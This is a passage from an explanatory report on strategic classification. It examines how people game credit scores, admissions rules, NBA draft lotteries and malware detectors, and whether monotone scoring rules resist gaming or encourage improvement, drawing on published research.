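| 40 | 28 | €180 | 34 | €360 |
| 42 | 30 | €240 | 36 | €480 |
| 46 | 34 | €400 | 40 | €800 |

For people with €100 accounts, the lender's selection improves until the cut-off reaches 42, and the burden rises with it. Past 42 the lender starts to turn away good customers, so both sides lose. Milli and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, raising the cut-off always increases accuracy up to a peak and then reduces it, while the burden never falls. If an institution improves its accuracy by moving away from the cut-off that would be best without gaming, it increases the burden on deserving people. Earlier research had mostly looked for the peak, but Milli and colleagues argue that an institution should often stop short of it. One example is a relief agency that must avoid wasting aid but whose genuine applicants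 have just lived through a disaster.

Their proof makes the strong assumption that people need no money or effort to move between features that imply the same chance of repayment, and need them only to reach features that imply a higher one. Hu and colleagues object that a student cannot get a higher admissions test score by accepting a worse record of extracurricular activities. A borrower also cannot exchange years of on-time payment for more accounts.

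Part of the result holds without the assumption. If the points stay the same, a higher cut-off still can't reduce the burden, because it only removes ways of getting accepted. But the assumption also makes every rule equivalent to some cut-off on the chance of repayment, so no rule can improve on a cut-off. Where some features are much easier to game than others, a lender may be able to gain accuracy with less burden on deserving people by changing the points, for example by giving fewer points for accounts.

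### When gaming costs some people more

In the table, the burden on people with €200 accounts is always twice as high, so the gap between the two groups widens as the cut-off rises, from €0 at a cut-off of 30 to €240 at 42. Milli and colleagues prove this for any two groups whose deserving members have the same features but whose costs differ by a constant factor.

The gap can also grow when points are equally hard for everyone to gain. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that, among people who repaid their debts, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so a larger share of them start below any given cut-off and have further to climb. Raising the cut-off then adds more to the burden on black borrowers, even if each point takes everyone the same effort. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed how hard a point is to gain,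 and the data do not show how many borrowers spent money or effort to raise their scores.

Hu and colleagues consider a lender that knows costs differ but has to apply one rule to everyone, as anti-discrimination law often requires. In the accounts example, the perfect cut-off is 42 for people with €100 accounts and 36 for people with €200 accounts. Going below 36 or above 42 only adds mistakes, so a sensible lender stays within that range. At 36 it wrongly lends to people with €100 accounts and true scores from 24 to 29, while at 42 it wrongly refuses people with €200 accounts and true scores from 30 to 35. In between, it makes some of both mistakes.

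Hu and colleagues prove that every mistake the lender makes favours the people who can game more easily. The proof covers a single feature with any increasing cost function, and several features with linear costs. It assumes that every change costs the disadvantaged group at least as much as the other group, that people respond optimally, and that the lender knows both groups' costs. It also assumes that the disadvantaged group deserves acceptance at the same score as the other group or a lower one.

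The lender's choice between the two ends of the range depends on what each kind of mistake costs it. If both groups are the same size and evenly spread over the scores, each point added to the cut-off replaces mistakes of one kind with an equal number of the other. A lender that considers both equally bad would have no preference. But a default usually costs a lender more than a lost customer does, so the lender would lean towards 42, where all the errors fall on people with expensive accounts.

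### A subsidy that helps nobody it scores

If unequal costs cause the trouble, one possible remedy is to reduce them for the disadvantaged group. Suppose the lender starts with a cut-off of 36 because it especially wants to avoid refusing good customers. It then offers to pay half the cost of each account for people who face the €200 price. Everyone can now buy 12 points for €600, so the lender can raise the cut-off to 42 and make no mistakes. The change affects deserving people in the subsidised group as follows.

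| True score | Cost of a loan before (cut-off 36) | Cost of a loan after (cut-off 42, half paid by lender) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | €600 | €600 |
| 34 | €200 | €400 |
| 38 | €0 | €200 |
| 42 | €0 | €0 |

Nobody in the group gains, and those in the middle end up worse off. In the other group, people with true scores from 24 to 29 lose their loans, and deserving people below 42 pay more than before. Only the lender can gain, if selecting borrowers better is worth more to it than the subsidy costs.

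Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the lender chooses the subsidy that suits it best. In their example, people have one feature between 0 and 1, and members of the disadvantaged group deserve acceptance if theirs is at least 0.3. Without a subsidy, the lender sets the cut-off at 0.398 and classifies everyone in that group correctly. With one, it pays 44% of the group's costs and raises the cut-off to 0.546, so deserving members who start below 0.348 are no longer accepted. Under the paper's cost functions, someone who starts at 0.35 spends 47% of what acceptance is worth to her without the subsidy and 99% with it.

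The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are typical. In the accounts example, the result reverses if the lender starts at 42. The subsidy then lets deserving people with true scores from 30 to 35 get loans and halves the costs of everyone else in the group who has to open accounts. The harm comes from the stricter cut-off, and Hu and colleagues note that a lender can avoid that harm by leaving its cut-off unchanged.

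The effect of a subsidy also depends on what it pays for. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models a subsidy for recourse that makes people better qualified, with the cost of manipulation unchanged. Under certain conditions on the costs, a larger subsidy in this model benefits the decision-maker, lowers people's costs, and shrinks the difference in cost between groups towards zero.

In the accounts example, though, such a subsidy would have to be large. For someone with €100 accounts, a year of on-time payment becomes the cheaper source of points only once it costs them less than €150, so the lender would have to pay more than €300 of the €450. For someone with €200 accounts, the lender would have to pay more than €150.

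A stricter cut-off is also easier to defend if it leads people to improve. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, find that it can do so when improvement costs more than manipulation but tends to raise the score further.

### Do people find the best response?

These results all assume that people can work out the easiest way to reach the cut-off. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested part of that assumption in September 2024 with 100 participants recruited online. Each participant advised a relative on how to spend ten hours improving a college application. A bar chart showed exactly how much weight an AI system gave each feature, such as the résumé or the cover letter. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature added 5 points to that feature's score, each of the next four added 2.5, and each hour after that added 1.

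| Features and weights | Participants | Found the best allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Two, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

When the four features had unequal weights, participants spread their time too evenly. They gave the most important feature about four hours too few on average, and 18 of the 24 spent time on the least important one, which was always a waste.

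The good results with similar weights are weak evidence that participants used the chart. An even split was one of the best allocations in both conditions, so a participant who ignored the chart and divided the hours equally would have counted as fully rational. The two conditions with unequal weights are a better test, and only 6 of 48 people passed.

Still, the task took only about five and a half minutes, and participants had one attempt and, in the reported design, no reward for a good answer. Real applicants have more at stake and can copy a friend or pay an adviser. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to swap tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations. The experiment also had no cut-off and no monetary cost, so it doesn't show how much people would pay for a loan or whether they would stop at 30 points.

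If many people respond badly or not at all, raising the cut-off can do more harm than the gaming it is meant to prevent. Suppose nobody in the accounts example opens an account. Raising the cut-off from 30 to 42 then keeps out no undeserving people, because none would have passed at 30, but it turns away every deserving person with a true score from 30 to 41. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) call this over-defence in *Beyond Rational Illusion*. They also describe the opposite error, under-defence, in which people overshoot because they fear rejection or misjudge their chances, and some get past a rule designed to stop only the response that takes the least effort.

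Lv and colleagues simulated both rational and psychologically biased behaviour on public datasets. On their credit data, a classifier built for perfectly rational people was right 76.1% of the time when the simulated people were rational and 69.5% when they were biased. A classifier built for biased people was right 82.4% of the time on the biased group. That advantage is expected, because the simulated biases came from the same body of theory as the classifier. The fall from 76.1% to 69.5% is more informative, because it shows how much accuracy a classifier might lose if it is built on a wrong assumption about behaviour.

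Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that a lender can do worse when applicants game its score badly than when they game it competently. This happens if their mistakes cause more deserving applicants than undeserving ones to fall short of the cut-off.

Milli and colleagues suggest raising the cut-off gradually, as people learn how the rule works, but this may not end well. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders and borrowers who adapt to each other over many rounds, without assuming that borrowers know the rule perfectly. Lenders can be lenient, moderate or strict. Qualified borrowers choose whether to pay for a better application, and unqualified ones choose between faking and improving. In the basic version, lenders tend to become strict and qualified borrowers tend to pay to satisfy them. Better detection of fakes lowers that cost,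 but when lenders adapt faster, the outcome can be worse, with gaming by unqualified borrowers prevailing. This model is also theoretical, and the researchers chose its payoffs, but it suggests that deserving people can bear a burden even when not everyone calculates perfectly.

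## Does monotonicity itself make a rule easier or harder to game?

A lender that responds to gaming by raising its cut-off leaves the easiest points as easy to gain as before. It could instead change which features earn points, and in which direction. A monotone rule restricts that choice, which affects gaming in two opposite ways. It can make it pointless to hide a fact or do worse on purpose, but it also lets everybody know which way to change a feature to improve their score. The net effect depends on whether people find it easier to raise a feature or to lower it.

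### Hiding a bad test score

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies applicants who can hide facts about themselves but cannot invent them. Its main example is American college admissions, where most colleges required an SAT or ACT score. A student could take both tests and report only the better result. The college could not tell her apart from a student who took only that test because her school required it.

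The college could reject anyone who left out a score if every applicant had taken both tests, but some honest applicants have no other score to report.

If each score is either high or low, the college in the paper's example would ideally accept anyone with a high SAT score and anyone who took only the ACT and did well, but reject students with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. Those students can withhold their SAT score, which makes them look exactly like students who never took the SAT. The college therefore has to accept both groups or neither.

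Some invented numbers show how it should choose.

| What the student has | Students | Deserve a place |
|---|---|---|
| High ACT, never took the SAT | 100 | 60 |
| High ACT, low SAT | 150 | 45 |

If nobody hid anything, the college would accept the 100 students who took only the ACT and reject the 150 with low SAT scores, making 40 + 45 = 85 mistakes. Once students start hiding low SAT scores, the same rule admits all 250 and makes 40 + 105 = 145 mistakes. Rejecting all 250 makes 60 + 45 = 105, so the college does better by accepting only students who report a high SAT score. Krishnaswamy and colleagues reach the same rule in their example. The 60 good students who took only the ACT lose their places because other students could imitate them.

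### Revealing more and scoring more

Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a rule truthful if nobody gains by hiding a feature. Let x be everything a person could report, and let x′ be the same record with some entries left blank. A rule f is truthful if

f(x) ≥ f(x′)

for every such pair. This is a kind of monotonicity, but it concerns how much a person reveals. It does not guarantee that the score rises with the value of any feature, and a rule that is monotone in every value may fail to be truthful.

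If a college averages whatever scores it receives, its rule is monotone in each score, but a student with 80 on one test and 60 on the other can raise her average from 70 to 80 by hiding the 60. A rule can also be truthful without being monotone. A college that accepted only students who reported a low SAT score would punish good results, but its rule would be truthful because nobody could get in by leaving out the SAT.

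Every truthful yes-or-no rule consists of a set of tests, each of which requires certain documents and checks what they contain. A person is accepted if she passes any one test, and she cannot pass a test without all of its required documents. Showing an extra document may let her pass another test, but it cannot make her fail one she would otherwise pass.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful rule works like this. Given a truthful rule, we can make one door for each possible set of documents, where the guard applies the rule to those documents alone. Someone who uses the door for everything she has gets the original decision. No other door gets her a better one, because hiding documents never helps under a truthful rule.

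A college loses nothing by using a truthful rule, provided people hide their scores as skilfully as possible. It could replace any rule with one that also openly accepts everyone who would have got in by hiding something, and its decisions would be the same. In the example, that means accepting all 250 students and making 145 mistakes. Being truthful therefore doesn't make a rule accurate. The improvement to 105 mistakes comes from choosing the truthful rule that makes the fewest.

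### Weights that cannot be negative

With many features, comparing every truthful rule becomes impractical. One of the methods that Krishnaswamy and colleagues propose is a small change to logistic regression, a standard tool for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total s into a probability p:

s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ, and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

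The model accepts anyone for whom p is at least 0.5. In the modified version, every feature is zero or positive, a blank counts as zero, and no feature may have a negative weight. Hiding a feature therefore cannot raise the total, because it replaces a contribution of zero or more with zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps and resets any negative weight to zero after each step.

This is a problem for features that should count against people, such as late payments. The model can't give them a negative weight, so it ignores them. One remedy is to reverse the feature. If nobody has more than ten late payments, the model can subtract each person's number from ten, so a person with two gets a value of 8 and hiding the number has the same effect as reporting ten. Another remedy is to divide the feature into bands and treat each band as a separate feature. This keeps the rule truthful,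 but the rule may stop being monotone in values, because a middle band can earn more points than the bands on either side.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested the method on credit data from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. They kept four features and selected records so that half the people deserved approval, which means guessing would be right about 50% of the time. They then deleted a fifth of the values at random to imitate data missing for non-strategic reasons. In the strategic tests, each simulated applicant hid whichever values it helped them most to hide.

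The table compares the constrained model with two ordinary ways of handling blanks. One trains a separate model for each combination of available features. The other fills each blank with an average or the most common value. In cells with two figures, the first is the accuracy when people report honestly and the second is the accuracy when they hide features.

| Dataset | Separate models | Blanks filled in | No negative weights | No negative weights, features in bands |
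|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.8% → 54.5% | 79.6% → 79.1% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| Germany | 63.1% → 50.8% | 66.3% → 58.0% | 65.4% | 65.1% |
| Poland | 67.0% → 51.1% | 71.4% → 66.0% | 63.9% | 69.8% |
| Taiwan | 66.5% → 59.0% | 67.0% → 61.8% | 49.9% | 64.6% |

On the Australian data, separate models did best when applicants were honest but were barely better than guessing when applicants hid information. An applicant can choose which fields to leave blank so that the most lenient model scores her. The constrained model scored 78.8% whether or not applicants hid information.

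Filling in blanks worked almost as well on the Australian data, but only by luck. An applicant gains from a blank only if the filled-in value looks better than her real one, and here the filled-in values mostly counted against applicants. With all the features instead of four, this was no longer the case, and accuracy fell from 80.2% to 70.1%.

The constrained model's worst result was 49.9% on the Taiwanese data, no better than chance. The four chosen features probably all measured something bad, such as how late people were with their payments, so the constraint kept the model from using any of them. Splitting the features into bands raised the result to 64.6%. The constraint works only if someone first prepares the features properly.

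When the features are well prepared, the constrained model gives up little accuracy with honest applicants and avoids a large loss when applicants hide features. With all the Polish features in bands, filling in blanks gave 78.3% accuracy with honest applicants, and the constrained model gave 77.3%. When applicants hid features, accuracy fell to 50.3% with filling in blanks but stayed at 77.3% with the constrained model. But these applicants were simulated and always found the best thing to hide. Real people are clumsier, as the participants in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment were, so an unconstrained model might lose less accuracy in practice. A truthful rule's accuracy doesn't depend on how skilled applicants are at hiding features.

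This harms people whose information is missing for honest reasons. A recent immigrant with no credit history gets the same zero as someone hiding a bad one. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge this harm and argue that some of it is unavoidable, because if one person could be accepted with a blank form, everyone else could hand in a blank form too.

### When losing pays

A rule that isn't monotone can give people a reason to damage their own results. The clearest example is the National Basketball Association (NBA) draft, in which North American professional teams take turns each year to choose young players entering the league. To help weak teams recover, the NBA holds a lottery for the first choice and has usually given the weakest teams the best odds. Fans call losing on purpose to improve those odds "tanking".

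Banchio and Munro (2021), in *Targeting in Tournaments with Dynamic Incentives*, point out that the total reward is not monotone in a team's results. Teams at the top earn money from the playoffs, teams at the bottom get good draft odds, and teams in between get neither. In their model, a team has a reason to try in a given game only if

(extra chance of the playoffs from winning) × (value of the playoffs) ≥ (extra chance of the first pick from losing) × (value of the pick).

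Late in the season, a poor team may have no chance of the playoffs whatever it does. The left side is then zero, and any improvement in its draft odds makes losing worthwhile. Banchio and Munro prove that every lottery based only on final rankings creates this incentive at some point if it favours lower-ranked teams. Only a lottery with equal odds for every team outside the playoffs avoids it. The NBA used one from 1985 to 1989 and abandoned it because it did not favour the worst teams.

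The proof's only requirement for the season is that some team can reach a point where a game no longer affects its playoff chances but still affects its final rank. Any real season has many such games.

Teams do seem to respond to incentives to lose. In 2002, the economists Taylor and Trogdon studied three NBA seasons. *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* (2021) summarises their finding that teams were more likely to lose when losing benefited them. According to the Associated Press' *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery process* (2026), five teams won fewer than 18% of their games after the mid-season break in 2025–26, more than in any earlier season. Bad teams lose many games even when they try to win, so we can't tell from those records how many defeats were deliberate. The league's $500,000 fine for the Utah Jazz is more direct evidence. Utah had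 kept two of its best players out of the fourth quarter in two games, one of which it still won, when winning too many games could have meant losing a high draft pick.

### Padding that does not help

Monotonicity can make malware detectors harder to game. A malware author can easily add harmless-looking content to a program but can't remove the harmful part without breaking it. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) proposes detectors whose suspicion score never falls as a program does more, so padding can't lower it.

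Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove a more general result. If attackers can only increase the features, a monotone detector is certain to withstand them. Conversely, any detector that withstands a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone one after suitable recoding of the features. The recoding is essential because an attacker who adds harmless items to a file can't lower the number of suspicious items, but can lower their share of the file. A student can similarly change her average by choosing which scores go into it.

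The protection can reduce detection. One earlier monotone detector caught about 13% less malware, which its designers regarded as a necessary trade-off for security, according to *More Is Never Less* (2026).

### One piece of advice for everybody

Students can't invent test scores, and attackers can't delete the harmful part of their programs, but loan applicants often have more freedom to change what the lender measures. Anna moved her savings in the direction the lender rewards by borrowing €2,500 from her brother for a day. Monotonicity makes gaming simpler for people like her.

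Monotonicity removes the risk that an applicant who inflates a feature will overshoot and score lower. The dip in the model's savings points, which penalized an honest saver with €4,500, would also have penalized Anna if she had borrowed €1,000 more to be safe, so a lender that removes the dip protects both of them.

Monotonicity also makes advice easier to pass on. If more savings never hurt an applicant, a website can tell all its readers to show as much as possible on the day they apply. With the dip, the right advice depends on how much each reader already has saved.

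Applicants who know which way each feature moves the score can use that knowledge even if the lender keeps the weights secret. Suppose a rule has four features and an applicant can set each of them to any of four levels, which makes 256 combinations. If the rule is monotone, the combination with the best level of every feature scores at least as high as the other 255, so an applicant who can easily improve all four features doesn't need to know the weights. Without monotonicity, any of the 256 could be the best.

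Under a monotone rule, an applicant who doesn't know the weights could waste money or effort on a feature that hardly counts, but changing that feature in the favorable direction can't lower their score.

Monotonicity helps people even more when they can try more than once. Suppose a lender offers an online eligibility checker, and an applicant wants to find the smallest savings balance that will get her accepted, in steps of €250 up to €20,000. There are 80 possible amounts. If the rule is monotone, she can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so she needs at most seven tries. If it isn't, a refusal at €10,000 doesn't rule out acceptance at €5,000, and she may have to try all 80.

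### Making it risky to lose too much

The NBA's new draft lottery is a real-world test of whether the risk of overshooting discourages people from gaming a rule. Under the previous odds, losing more games never reduced a team's chance of the first pick. On 28 May 2026, the league approved a lottery for the 2027 to 2029 drafts in which the worst teams no longer have the best odds.

| Where a team finishes | Chance of the first pick |
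|---|---|
| Three worst records in the league | 5.4% each |
| Fourth- to tenth-worst records | 8.1% each |
| Ninth and tenth in each half of the league | 5.4% each |
| Loser of the game between seventh and eighth in each half | 2.7% each |

Teams that finish seventh to tenth in their half of the league play extra "play-in" games for the last playoff places. A team that drops into the bottom three now loses a third of its chance of the first pick. Scientific American's *Tanking is ruining NBA basketball. Can math save it?* observed before the vote that the best plan is to play badly "but not too badly".

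In *The Lottery Math That Could Shut Down the NBA Trade Deadline*, Engelmann (2026) wrote on 1 December that more teams seemed to be trying to win than in recent years. This is an analyst's impression from the first weeks of one season. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026) notes that researchers have struggled to attribute teams' behaviour to earlier lottery changes.

The dip in the new odds discourages deliberate losing at the bottom of the table but rewards it in the middle. Engelmann calculates that the best place to finish is now eleventh in the conference, just outside the play-in games. A team in tenth place can raise its odds from 5.4% to 8.1% by dropping one place. Ziller (2026), in *Watching for drop-outs*, therefore expects tanking to shift up the standings, to teams that could have competed for a playoff place.

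Under another proposal, the league would publish the whole formula, but teams would still be unsure whether winning or losing would help their draft position. Some draft systems reward losses up to a certain date and wins after it, so a team that knows the date can lose until then and then start winning. Benesh (2026), in *Reducing the Incentive to Tank*, suggests a date that nobody can know until the season is over. A team's wins would start to count towards its draft position once it had lost more games than the sixth-placed team in its conference would lose all season.

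Benesh works through the Portland Trail Blazers' 2023–24 season. The sixth-placed team, New Orleans, finished with 33 defeats, so Portland's wins would have counted from its 34th defeat on 2 February. If New Orleans had won its last game in April, Portland's wins would have counted from 28 January. So whether Portland was better off winning or losing its game on 29 January depended on a result eleven weeks later.

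The uncertainty covers only part of the season. Since 2000, sixth-placed teams have lost between 28 and 41 games in full-length seasons, so a team that wanted a good pick could still lose its first 29 games with confidence. A lender could hardly copy the idea, because an applicant who couldn't tell whether savings would help or hurt her would find the score harder to game but also couldn't plan.

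### Published but not monotone

If a lender publishes a rule that isn't monotone, the irregularities prevent gaming only by people who can't work them out. The American military academy at West Point traditionally gives a cash prize to the lowest-ranking cadet who graduates. A cadet trying to win it can easily score too low and fail, so gaming the rule took more skill than doing well. Banchio and Munro quote a 1973 graduate who recalled that the contenders had to know the material perfectly, because they needed to choose exactly how many questions to get wrong.

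Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Strategic Screening*, found a related weakness in multi-stage selection processes. Suppose a person starts with two features, a and b, both at zero, and the effort of changing them equals the straight-line distance she moves. She must first pass a test that requires 4b − 3a ≥ 1 and then one that requires a ≥ 1. Raising a hurts her on the first test but helps her on the second.

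If she had to pass both tests at once, she would need a = 1 and b = 1, at a cost of √2, or about 1.41. Because the tests come one after the other, she can instead raise b to 0.25, pass the first test, then raise a to 1 and pass the second, at a total cost of 1.25. By the end she would fail the first test, since 4 × 0.25 − 3 × 1 = −2, but nobody checks it again. A borrower could do something similar if a lender first turned away people with many accounts and later asked for proof of several.

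The saving in this example is modest, but Cohen and colleagues show that, depending on the pair of tests, the direct route can cost any number of times more than the staged one. They also show that a standard optimisation method finds the cheapest route efficiently. An applicant who knows the tests and can run the calculation, or pay someone to run it, has an advantage over one who can't.

The trick gives no advantage if all the tests are monotone in the same direction. If a person raises a feature to pass one test, the increase can't hurt her on the next, so she never has a reason to undo it. By the last test she satisfies all of them at once, and she could have made the same changes at the start. Monotonicity doesn't stop her from gaming the tests, but she has to change enough to pass all of them together.

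### Which direction is cheap?

A monotone rule is harder to game when the change it rewards is hard to make and the opposite change is easy, and easier to game when the rewarded change is the easy one. The table below is this report's own analysis, combining the cases above.

| | People can cheaply raise the feature | People can cheaply lower or hide the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule rewards a higher value** | Open to gaming: savings borrowed for a day | Resistant: test scores that students can hide but not fake |
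| **The rule rewards a lower value** | Resistant: missed payments, which anyone can add but few can erase | Open to gaming: declared wealth, or a basketball team's wins |

In the cases the table marks "resistant", monotonicity protects against gaming. A rule that changed direction would reward people for something they can easily do, such as leaving out a score or missing another payment. In the cases marked "open to gaming", monotonicity makes gaming easier because it removes the risk of going too far. A dip like the one in the NBA's new odds may discourage some people from gaming, but in a credit score it would also penalize honest people.

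The two fairness norms that Wang and Gupta defend, not penalising merit and favouring the less fortunate, are open to different kinds of gaming. Rewarding merit is safe from gaming when people can hide their merits but not fake them, as with a test score sent directly by the testing company, but not when they can borrow or buy the evidence. Favouring the less fortunate is vulnerable wherever people can hide what they have, as families do when they shelter savings before applying for student aid.

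Hidden wealth is also harder to deal with than a hidden test score. A college can see that an SAT score is missing and treat it as a low score. Leaving out a bank account only makes the reported total smaller, so an agency that wants to penalise the omission first has to find the account.

The norm of favouring the less fortunate is harder to game when someone other than the person being scored measures the need. Wang and Gupta mention that the American transplant system gives sicker patients priority. A patient can exaggerate her symptoms, but faking a hospital's blood test would be much harder.

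The table covers one feature at a time, on the assumption that the same changes are easy for everyone. Real features often change together, which can help the lender. On the small loan scorecard, someone with no other applications who opened four accounts in a year would gain 20 points for the accounts but lose 20 for the applications, since each new account requires one.

That leaves savings as the scorecard's weak point, since anyone who can borrow €5,000 for a day can gain up to 20 points. An applicant with one missed payment, four accounts, no other applications and no savings has 60 points, and borrowing €2,500 from a relative would raise her score to the cut-off of 70. With a second missed payment she would start from 40, and even borrowing the full €5,000 would bring her only to 60.

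## Can a monotone rule reward improvement instead of gaming?

So far the lender has only tried to stop people like Anna, who borrowed her savings for a day. Ben also responded to the scorecard, but he did it by spending less for ten months, which the lender would be glad to see everyone do. The lender might be able to set its points so that improving is the easiest way to reach the cut-off. Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out when a monotone rule can do this, using a teacher and a student as their main example.

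### Dividing the hours

A student has a fixed number of hours for a course. She can study, cheat on the test or copy her homework from the internet. The teacher sees her test and homework scores but can't see how she spends her time.

| One hour of | Points on the test | Points on the homework |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

On either task alone, an hour of cheating raises the score more than an hour of studying. But suppose the test counts for a share w of the grade and the homework for the rest. If scores rise in proportion to effort, an hour of studying adds 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2 to the grade, whatever w is. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3w, and an hour of copying homework adds 3(1 − w). Studying adds at least as much as either when w is between one third and two thirds. With equal weights, an hour of cheating on either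 task adds only 1.5. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating on it adds 2.4, so the student stops studying.

Studying is the better strategy because it raises both scores at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that a review site could use the same effect by ranking restaurants on both their ratings and their number of visitors. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food raises both measures.

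In the general model, feature i depends on effort as follows:

Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + … + αₘᵢxₘ)

Here xⱼ is the effort spent on action j, and αⱼᵢ is how much a unit of that effort contributes to the feature. The function fᵢ always rises but may flatten, so the tenth hour can add less than the first. This flattening changes which weights work. If a student already studies all the time, and more effort would add half as much to the test score as to the homework score, the test has to make up between 50% and 80% of the grade.

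### How cheaply can cheating replace studying?

Now suppose the material is harder, and an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each score. The student can gain the same point on each with 20 minutes of cheating on the test and 20 minutes of copying, then use the remaining 20 minutes to raise her scores further. No monotone rule can therefore get her to study.

Kleinberg and Raghavan call the crucial quantity substitutability. It is the least total effort that does at least as much for every feature as one unit of the desired action:

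κ = min (y₁ + … + yₘ), where α₁ᵢy₁ + … + αₘᵢyₘ ≥ αₛᵢ for every feature i

Each yⱼ ≥ 0 is the amount of effort spent on action j, and s is the desired action. An hour of studying can always replace itself, so κ is at most 1. In the harder course, κ is 2/3. In the original course, cheating would take 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 of an hour to match an hour of studying, so κ is 1. A monotone rule can get the student to spend all her time studying exactly when κ = 1.

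They also prove that if any monotone rule can induce a given division of effort, a linear rule with no negative weights can induce it too. When no mix of actions can replace studying with less effort, the teacher can choose such weights so that an hour of studying raises a student's score at least as much as an hour of anything else. A more elaborate monotone formula would therefore give her students no better incentives than a weighted sum they can add up themselves.

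### Too many aims, or too many students

The same arithmetic can favour the wrong activity. Suppose a school wants its pupils to study both literature and science. An hour on either subject adds 3 points to that subject's test, while an hour of coaching in exam technique adds 2 points to both tests. The school can get pupils to study only literature by giving that test at least two thirds of the weight, and it can do the same for science. But it can't get them to study both, because an hour split evenly between the subjects adds 1.5 points to each test, and 45 minutes of coaching adds just as much. Kleinberg and Raghavan use this structure to prove that finding the best achievable mix of activities is NP-hard in general.

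Their results also assume that everyone the rule scores has the same options. Suppose Dana has a copy of the test and gains 5 points an hour by cheating on it, but only 2.5 by copying homework. She studies only if the test carries between 20% and 40% of the grade. Her classmate Emil has a friend who shares homework answers, so he gains 5 points an hour by copying homework and 2.5 by cheating on the test. He studies only if the test carries between 60% and 80%. No single set of weights gets both to study, and with equal weights they both cheat.

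### Would it help to drop monotonicity?

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove their impossibility result only for monotone rules, so a teacher might hope to do better with a rule that sometimes penalizes higher scores. The following argument is this report's, not theirs.

In the harder course, nine hours of studying produce 9 points on each task. Three hours of cheating on the test and three hours of copying produce the same two scores and save the student three hours. Any rule that uses only those scores, monotone or not, must give her the same grade either way. If she has a better use for those three hours, she will cheat.

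The argument depends on the student valuing her spare time. If she didn't, the teacher could give top marks only for exactly 9 and 9. Cheating would save her three hours she had no use for, so she might as well study.

It also depends on cheating producing exactly the same scores. Suppose the only shortcut is a stolen folder of answers, and each hour with it adds 2 points to the test and 6 to the homework. After four and a half hours, a student has 9 on the test and 27 on the homework. A monotone rule can't grade her below someone with 9 on both, but another rule could penalise homework that is far better than the test. She could avoid the penalty by handing in only a third of the stolen homework, while it would still lower the grade of an honest student who does badly under exam pressure.

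The problem in the harder course is therefore the features, not the shape of the rule. If the teacher adds a supervised oral exam, on which an hour of studying earns 1 point and cheating earns nothing, κ returns to 1. A linear rule then works again, as long as the test and the homework each count for no more than a third of the grade.

### From grades to loans

A student gains from every extra point, whereas a loan applicant only needs to reach the cut-off. Kleinberg and Raghavan left yes-or-no decisions like the loan open. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) studies them for linear scores, and also allows one feature to affect another.

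If costs are proportional to effort, Hu and colleagues' "bang for your buck" principle still holds, but the points from improving a feature now include those from its effects on other features. So the rule induces the right behaviour if some desirable feature adds more points per euro than every undesirable one.

In the earlier example, a lender gave 2 points for an account costing €100 and 3 points for a year of on-time payment costing €450. To make on-time payment the cheaper source of points, the lender would have to give more than 9 points for each year of it. But if 2 and 3 were the points that best predicted repayment, this change would make the score worse at predicting who will repay.

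When each further change to a feature is harder than the last, people spread their effort across features, as in Ebrahimi and colleagues' model. The lender can then shift effort towards on-time payment, but people will still put some effort into accounts as long as accounts add any points.

### What causes repayment?

The teacher knew that studying leads to learning, but a lender knows much less about whether the features it scores lead to repayment. People with savings may repay more often because they can keep paying after losing a job, or because careful people both save and repay. Rewarding savings increases repayment in the first case, but in the second it only increases saving. Records of past loans may look the same in both cases.

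Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, measure a rule's incentives by their effect on the outcome:

improvement = average outcome after people respond − average outcome before

They say the rule encourages improvement if the result is positive, and gaming otherwise. Their example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule improves the applicants if contributing makes people better engineers, but it only produces more contributions if good engineers simply tend to contribute more.

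They prove that anyone with a general method for designing rules that encourage improvement could also use it to discover what causes what. Take two linked variables, such as contributions and skill. Treat skill as the outcome, and suppose people can freely change their contributions but can't directly change anything else. If the method finds a rule that raises skill, contributions must cause skill. If it finds that no such rule exists, skill must cause contributions. Repeating this for every linked pair shows which variable in each pair is the cause. The proof assumes that every cause can be changed in some way that improves its effect on average.

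Observational data generally can't settle those directions, so a lender can't expect to find good incentives by fitting a model to past loans. Miller and colleagues stress that the task is still possible, because experiments can supply the missing knowledge.

A rule can reward improvement even if it uses features that don't cause the outcome. A test score doesn't cause learning, but the teacher's rule worked because studying was the student's best way to raise her scores. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule based entirely on a symptom produces improvement because changing the cause and the symptom together is easier than changing the symptom alone.

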